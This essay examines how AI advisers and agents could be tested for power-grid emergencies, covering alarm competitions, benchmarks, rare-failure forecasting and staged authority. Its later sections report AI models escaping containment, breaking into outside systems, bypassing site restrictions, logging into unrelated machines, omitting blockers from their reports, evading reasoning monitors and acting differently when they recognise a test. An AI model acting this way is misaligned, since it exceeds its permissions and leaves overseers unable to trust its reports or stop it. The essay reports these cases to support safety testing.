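The 2021 edition of the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competition tested whether a program could warn an operator before failing. Entrants' programs, called agents, ran a simulated grid of 36 substations for 24 separate weeks. An opponent disconnected one line at a time, about once a day. The warnings made up 30 percent of each agent's score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

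Marot and colleagues gave each agent an "attention budget" to discourage constant alarms. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent that raised alarms too often would be unable to raise one when it needed to.

A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The published results fit this formula:

**score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − m) / 25)²)**

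Here m is the number of minutes between the warning and the blackout. The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it reports match the squared version. A warning 35 minutes ahead earned 100 points, and one 20 minutes ahead earned 64. An agent lost a third of these points if it named the wrong one of three areas. It lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid warning and earned 100 for a week without a blackout.

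| Agent | Weeks without a blackout | Blackouts with a valid warning | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 16 of 24 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Second place | 16 of 24 | 4 of 8 | 0.78 |

The two agents failed to give a valid warning in 7 of their 16 blackouts. In six of these, the best-timed alarm came only 10 minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes before. The scores also imply that eight of the nine valid warnings named the wrong area, so an operator who trusted them would have started by studying the wrong part of the grid.

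Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two other programs, one that never acted and one that used simulations to choose actions. Their first rule raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack.

| Program running the grid | Successful warnings, first rule | Successful warnings, second rule |
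|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Chooses actions by simulation | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The more capable program's failures were harder to warn operators about. The program could fix many simple overloads by itself, so the alarm rules often wasted their limited number of alarms on problems it was about to solve. The blackouts that remained had more complicated causes. A warning system tested with one controller may therefore do worse after developers improve that controller, so they should test the two together after every update.

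The competition measured warnings but not whole handovers, because no human operator took part. The attention budget was a formula, and no one tried to save the grid after an alarm. The winners' methods are also hard to study, because none of the winning teams appears to have published a paper on its entry, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

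### Language-model advisers

A language model could help an operator understand an emergency sooner by searching procedures, summarising alarms and suggesting actions. Choi, Jain and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory proposed such an adviser in *eGridGPT* (2024). Their design tests suggestions on a simulated copy of the grid before a human operator decides what to do. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations also presents AI as support for operators, who remain in charge.

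Language models have improved greatly since 2024, but this does not remove the difficulty that Bainbridge described. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 5 percent of cases and operators catch 80 percent of its mistakes. They will then follow wrong advice in 1 percent of cases. If a newer version is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, operators may come to trust it and catch only 20 percent of its mistakes. They will then still follow wrong advice in 0.8 percent of cases, although the adviser makes one fifth as many mistakes.

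Trainers can insert wrong advice into simulator exercises and count how often operators accept it. They should include some advice that the grid simulation fails to show is wrong. They should also time the operators with and without the adviser, because reading and checking its explanation takes time.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. These requirements cover part of a good handover, but the Act does not set a minimum warning time. An AI system that only summarises information may fall outside the high-risk category, even if operators come to depend on it.

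A language model advising operators also needs accurate plans. Red Eléctrica's staff performed more than 7,000 remote switching operations to restore supply after the 2025 blackout. In a report of 30 September 2026, Spain's regulator, the CNMC, called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had comprehensively tested the process beforehand. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that some power stations in the restoration plans were unavailable when operators needed them, so staff had to use others. The CNMC wants Red Eléctrica to monitor these stations more closely and prevent their planned outages from coinciding. A language model that relied on the written plans would have recommended the same unavailable stations, unless it had current information about which ones could start.

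## AI agents in emergencies they have rarely seen

Unlike a language model that only advises operators, an AI agent can do harm directly, because it acts through tools. On a grid, it might change a power station's output or open a circuit breaker. The agent's underlying model may also be used to write software and answer email, and its developer may never have tested it on a failing grid.

Suppose a grid operator wants an agent to relieve overloaded lines, which usually has to be done within minutes. The table pairs six engineering practices with the closest equivalents used by AI developers.

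| Engineering practice | Nearest practice for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Fixed scenarios with pass criteria | Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks |
| Real device connected to a simulated grid | Real model in a copy of its working environment |
| Search for dangerous combinations | Automated attackers that look for inputs the model handles badly |
| Failure-free test counts | Forecasts of rare behaviour from small samples |
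| Independent backup | Monitors and a central system for halting the model |
| Retest after every incident | New tests built from the incident |

### Benchmarks for grid and plant work

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent can find pairs of outages that would overload other lines. The agent gets data on the grid, a set of tools and a limited budget for checking its answers. It then submits a report, and a hidden program recalculates the physics before scoring it, so a well-written report with wrong numbers does not earn a good score. The pilot compared simple scripts with four language-model agents on versions of a standard 39-bus grid.

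That grid has 46 lines and transformers, and an ordinary program can check all 1,035 pairs of them, which makes the agent's answers easy to mark. But the pilot uses a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could not represent the overvoltage in Spain. It also models the grid only after it has settled, leaving out the seconds when it is changing. A good score would show that an agent can carry out an engineer's study, but not that it can control a grid during an emergency.

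*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), another test for agents in this field, cites several other tests, including ElecBench for dispatch (deciding which power stations run) and PFBench for power-flow calculations. For industrial plants, IBM's AssetOpsBench includes maintenance tasks, such as interpreting sensor readings from chillers. These tasks are closer to office work than to emergency control.

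Benchmarks also rarely have a pass mark like the frequency limits for load shedding. A score of 95 percent may be excellent for an assistant, but a grid operator needs to know what the agent does in the other 5 percent of cases.

### The real agent on a simulated job

A real AI agent is easier to connect to a simulation than a real relay, because the agent is already software. But its surroundings are harder to simulate, since they include files, messages and other people's work.

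OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on safety tests of the model, which was released in September. It describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against the intentions of its users or developer) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sample of 54,000 tasks is large, and real tasks are better test material than invented ones, so the result is good evidence that the newer model behaves better in ordinary software work. It is weak evidence about emergencies of any kind, because if one task in 10,000 were an emergency, the sample would contain only about five.

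Simulated work can also reveal faults that a benchmark score would not show. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

If an agent in a control room could not read the data from one substation, failing to report this would be a serious fault, because operators might think the agent had checked the whole grid. FirstEnergy's staff were misled in the same way in 2003, when their alarm system failed without their knowledge.

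OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The same model can therefore pass or fail a test depending on its instructions, much as a relay can depending on its settings. A grid operator would have to test the agent with the tools and instructions it will use in service.

### Searching for failures

AI developers search for failures mainly by attacking their own models. OpenAI's automated attackers talk with the model and adjust their approach based on its answers. They get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also used attackers that were not used in training, which makes it harder for a model to pass by learning a particular attacker's habits.

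Prompt injections are attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of them in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23 percent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would still have a 19 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and an 88 percent chance in 1,000.

Such attacks matter for a grid agent that reads outside messages, but most past grid emergencies began with weather, broken equipment or wrong settings. Testers could look for emergencies like these with adaptive stress testing, in which the attacking program would choose which lines fail, which sensors stop reporting and which messages arrive late.

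This search is slower for an AI agent than for an ordinary controller because testers need to run each combination of failures more than once. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may handle a combination once and mishandle it the next time. If testers ran each combination only once, they could discard a dangerous one because the agent happened to pass.

### What 1,000 clean tests would show

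Suppose the overload agent handles 1,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. The formula for failure-free tests gives an upper limit on its failure rate:

**1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence**

This limit applies to real emergencies only if the simulated emergencies resemble them and the tests are independent. The next table shows how quickly the limit weakens.

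| The 1,000 tests | Tests that count | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic and independent | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| The agent recognises 900 as tests and behaves differently in them | 100 | 3% |
| Variations on 20 basic emergencies, with the same outcome in every variation | 20 | 14% |
| Unlike any real emergency | 0 | None |

Testers can easily produce the case in the third row by accident. A language model asked to write 1,000 emergencies may repeat the same few stories with different names and numbers.

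Even the best case leaves considerable risk. If an agent faced 100 overloads a year and failed in 0.3 percent of them, it would fail about once every three years.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A count of passes also doesn't measure how close the agent came to failing. If a model answers one request safely every time and another only 999 times in 1,000, a single trial of each would probably show two passes.

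Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test query produces an unwanted output, then forecast the highest probability they would find among many more queries. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the AI company whose models they studied.

The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

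1. Estimate the probability *p* of the unwanted output for each query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to fractions too small to appear in the test.

The line has the form:

**ln(1/n) = aψ + b**

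Here 1/n is the fraction of queries with a score of at least ψ, and a and b are constants estimated from the fit. If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, so the forecast continues in the same way:

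| Number of queries | Highest expected probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably see no failure at all.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to obtain harmful instructions. The researchers based forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In a second experiment, they gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

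They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
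| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of background instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method did clearly better than the bell curve, underestimating the highest probability in 34 percent of cases rather than 72 percent. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

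But some of its forecasts were far off. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The share within a factor of ten was 86 percent when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

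The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source and differ only in number. It could help estimate how often the overload agent would mishandle familiar overloads over a much longer period, but it could not forecast how the agent would respond to its first cascade of overvoltage trips.

Measuring rare failures in agents would also take a lot of computing time, because a failure probability near one in 1,000 takes thousands of trials to measure, and each trial is a whole emergency instead of a single answer. At five minutes per trial, running 1,000 trials of each of 1,000 emergencies would take one copy of the agent 9.5 years, though 1,000 copies running in parallel could finish in three and a half days.

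A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), presents a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query. The researchers split a set of reworded harmful requests in two and found that estimates from one part reliably predicted the worst cases in the other. Because both parts came from the same set, this experiment does not test a new kind of request either.

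### Agents that recognise a test

A relay responds the same way to a technician's test current and to a real fault. Language models, however, can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it would behave in a real emergency.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes other research from that year in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, often identified the precise purpose of an alignment test.

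Models have become much more capable since then. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that this means OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

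This is a reasonable worry, but signs of awareness do not prove that awareness changed the scores. To find out, testers would need to compare the model's behaviour on the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test. They also cannot rely only on what a model writes. In its September report, OpenAI measured reasoning about grading and monitoring from the model's written chain of thought, so it could miss cases where the model recognised a test but did not write that down.

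Testers can at least find out which tests AI models most easily recognise as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures this for individual benchmarks, as well as how well each model detects tests in general. A developer could use it to find and replace a test that models easily recognise.

An agent that goes through 1,000 exercises for every real emergency can always guess "this is an exercise" and be right 99.9 percent of the time, however realistic the exercises are. The test still works if the agent cannot tell exercises from real emergencies, because it will then behave the same way in both, and testers will see any carelessness. The danger is that small clues, such as a textbook grid, an empty message history or a clock that does not match the weather data, will reveal the exercise. A copy of the operator's own control-room system, fed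 with live data, would contain fewer of these clues.

### Open-ended inputs and frequent updates

A distance relay reads a few currents and voltages, whereas an AI agent may read alarms, procedures, maintenance notes and messages from staff. Any of these can be wrong, missing or out of date, so testers cannot list all the combinations the way they can list every pair of lines on a small grid.

Agents also work for longer than earlier models did. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of being a serious mistake, a task of 10 actions has about a 1 percent chance of containing one, and a task of 1,000 actions has a 63 percent chance.

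OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned. The short trial with few users was therefore more informative than the earlier tests, but it could reveal only failures common enough to appear in that time.

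Frequent model updates make evidence about earlier versions less useful. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the one on GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. If a grid has a serious emergency once a year on average, the chance of at least one in 75 days is 19 percent.

A grid operator could keep using the older version for as long as the developer supports it. Doing so would preserve the test record, but the operator would miss later improvements, including better resistance to attacks. Reactor engineers face the same choice with software that is hard to reapprove, but usually not every few months.

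European rules address part of this. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk. Connecting a model to a grid's controls seems to be such a case, but a general report on the model would not replace tests of the agent in that job.

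### Backups and the 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. If one fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert staff. OpenAI does not yet rely on training alone to prevent harm during research, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

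OpenAI can also halt its research models from one place. Its *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The models also stop if Control Room goes down. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to stored copies of the permission each model needs to keep running, and reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

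An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why automatic shutdowns need testing. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

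This was a dangerous undetected failure, the kind that proof tests are meant to reveal. A proof test would have to start with a false alert and end with a stopped model, because checking only the stop command would miss a broken link between the alert and the command.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or program decides to stop the model. Including the detection and response times of 20 September, a working halt would have taken more than 18 minutes. That could be fast enough for a slow overload, but not for a collapse like Spain's.

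Stopping is also a safer default in research than on a grid. A research model that halts leaves an experiment unfinished, but an agent that halts partway through moving power from one line to another could leave the first line open and the second overloaded. A grid operator therefore needs a backup that takes over, such as a simple rule that reduces generation when a line stays above its limit.

The backup should depend as little as possible on the model it guards. Many monitors are themselves language models and could share that model's blind spots. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A device that measures the current on a line does not read the agent's reasoning, so this kind of evasion cannot affect it.

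### Safety cases without a reliability figure

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those for nuclear reactors. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard for AI safety cases to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

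The dispute over Sizewell B's software supports OpenAI's caution, because it arose even though the software had only one task and a modest reliability target. A general-purpose model performs so many tasks that no single failure rate could cover them all.

A case limited to one job is more realistic. The grid operator could claim that its agent will worsen an overload in no more than one use in 100, and that a separate device will catch most of those errors. Both claims are modest enough to test. The case would cover the agent only in that job, with the tools and instructions used in the tests.

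### New tests after an incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigations.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

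NERC's loadability test for relays also grew out of a single incident, the 2003 blackout. The drop from 48 percent to zero is large, and the model may well have improved. But unlike a relay, a model may detect that it is being tested, especially if the test is based on a famous incident. Six days after publishing its safety report, OpenAI revised it to explain how the test related to the model's training. It also added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

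Incident reporting is much weaker for AI agents than for the grid. NERC can calculate a misoperation rate because relay owners have to review every operation. OpenAI's policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides when people disagree. TechSpot reports that one of the company's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June 2026, but the authorities learned of it only in September. There is also no industry-wide count of how often agents act correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents.

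### Giving the agent a narrower job

Many of these difficulties come from giving an agent free use of its tools. A grid operator can instead limit the agent to an interface with a short list of permitted actions.

Suppose the overload agent can choose among ten approved actions, one at a time, and must wait five minutes between them. Three decisions then have 1,000 possible sequences. At one second per simulation, engineers can check every sequence from a given state of the grid in 17 minutes. This covers everything the agent can do in those three decisions, so they do not need to predict what it will read or how it will reason.

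The interface has to enforce limits on the agent's actions, because an agent told to "use only these ten actions" can still take others. A short list can also leave out the one action that an unusual emergency requires, as it can for controllers trained in Grid2Op. The agent should therefore be able to report that none of its actions will work, and testers should include emergencies where that is the right answer.

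Replays of real incidents can make the tests more realistic. In July 2026 OpenAI replayed, with new safeguards, a small set of internal tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model detected that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines.

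A grid operator could replay its own emergencies in the same way, with a simulator taking over once the agent does something the original staff did not. Famous blackouts are poor choices because a language model was probably trained on the official reports. An agent may perform well on the Ohio blackout of 2003 only because its training data included which line tripped next. Unpublished near misses, or old events moved to a different grid, would be better tests.

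The operator can also increase the agent's authority in stages. OpenAI does something similar when it moves a model from isolated research to staff use and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. For the overload agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Recommend actions that nobody carries out | Good results when engineers simulate its recommendations |
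| Advice | Recommend actions for an operator to approve | Few bad recommendations, and operators who catch them |
| Limited control | Take one approved action during a mild overload | No broken limits, and successful handovers in drills |
| Emergency control | Take several actions during a severe overload | Many realistic simulated emergencies and a tested backup |

At the stage when OpenAI's staff use the model, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so it has more ways to do harm just as its isolation ends. A grid operator can avoid this risk by keeping the narrow interface and the separate backup at every stage.

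Operating experience can justify the early stages, because mild overloads are common, but not the last one. If severe overloads happen once a year, it would take 299 years without a failure to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the agent fails in fewer than one in 100. The evidence for emergency control would have to come mostly from simulation, and testers would have to repeat most of that work for each new version of the model. Tests of the interface and the backup would remain valid, as long as neither depends on the model.
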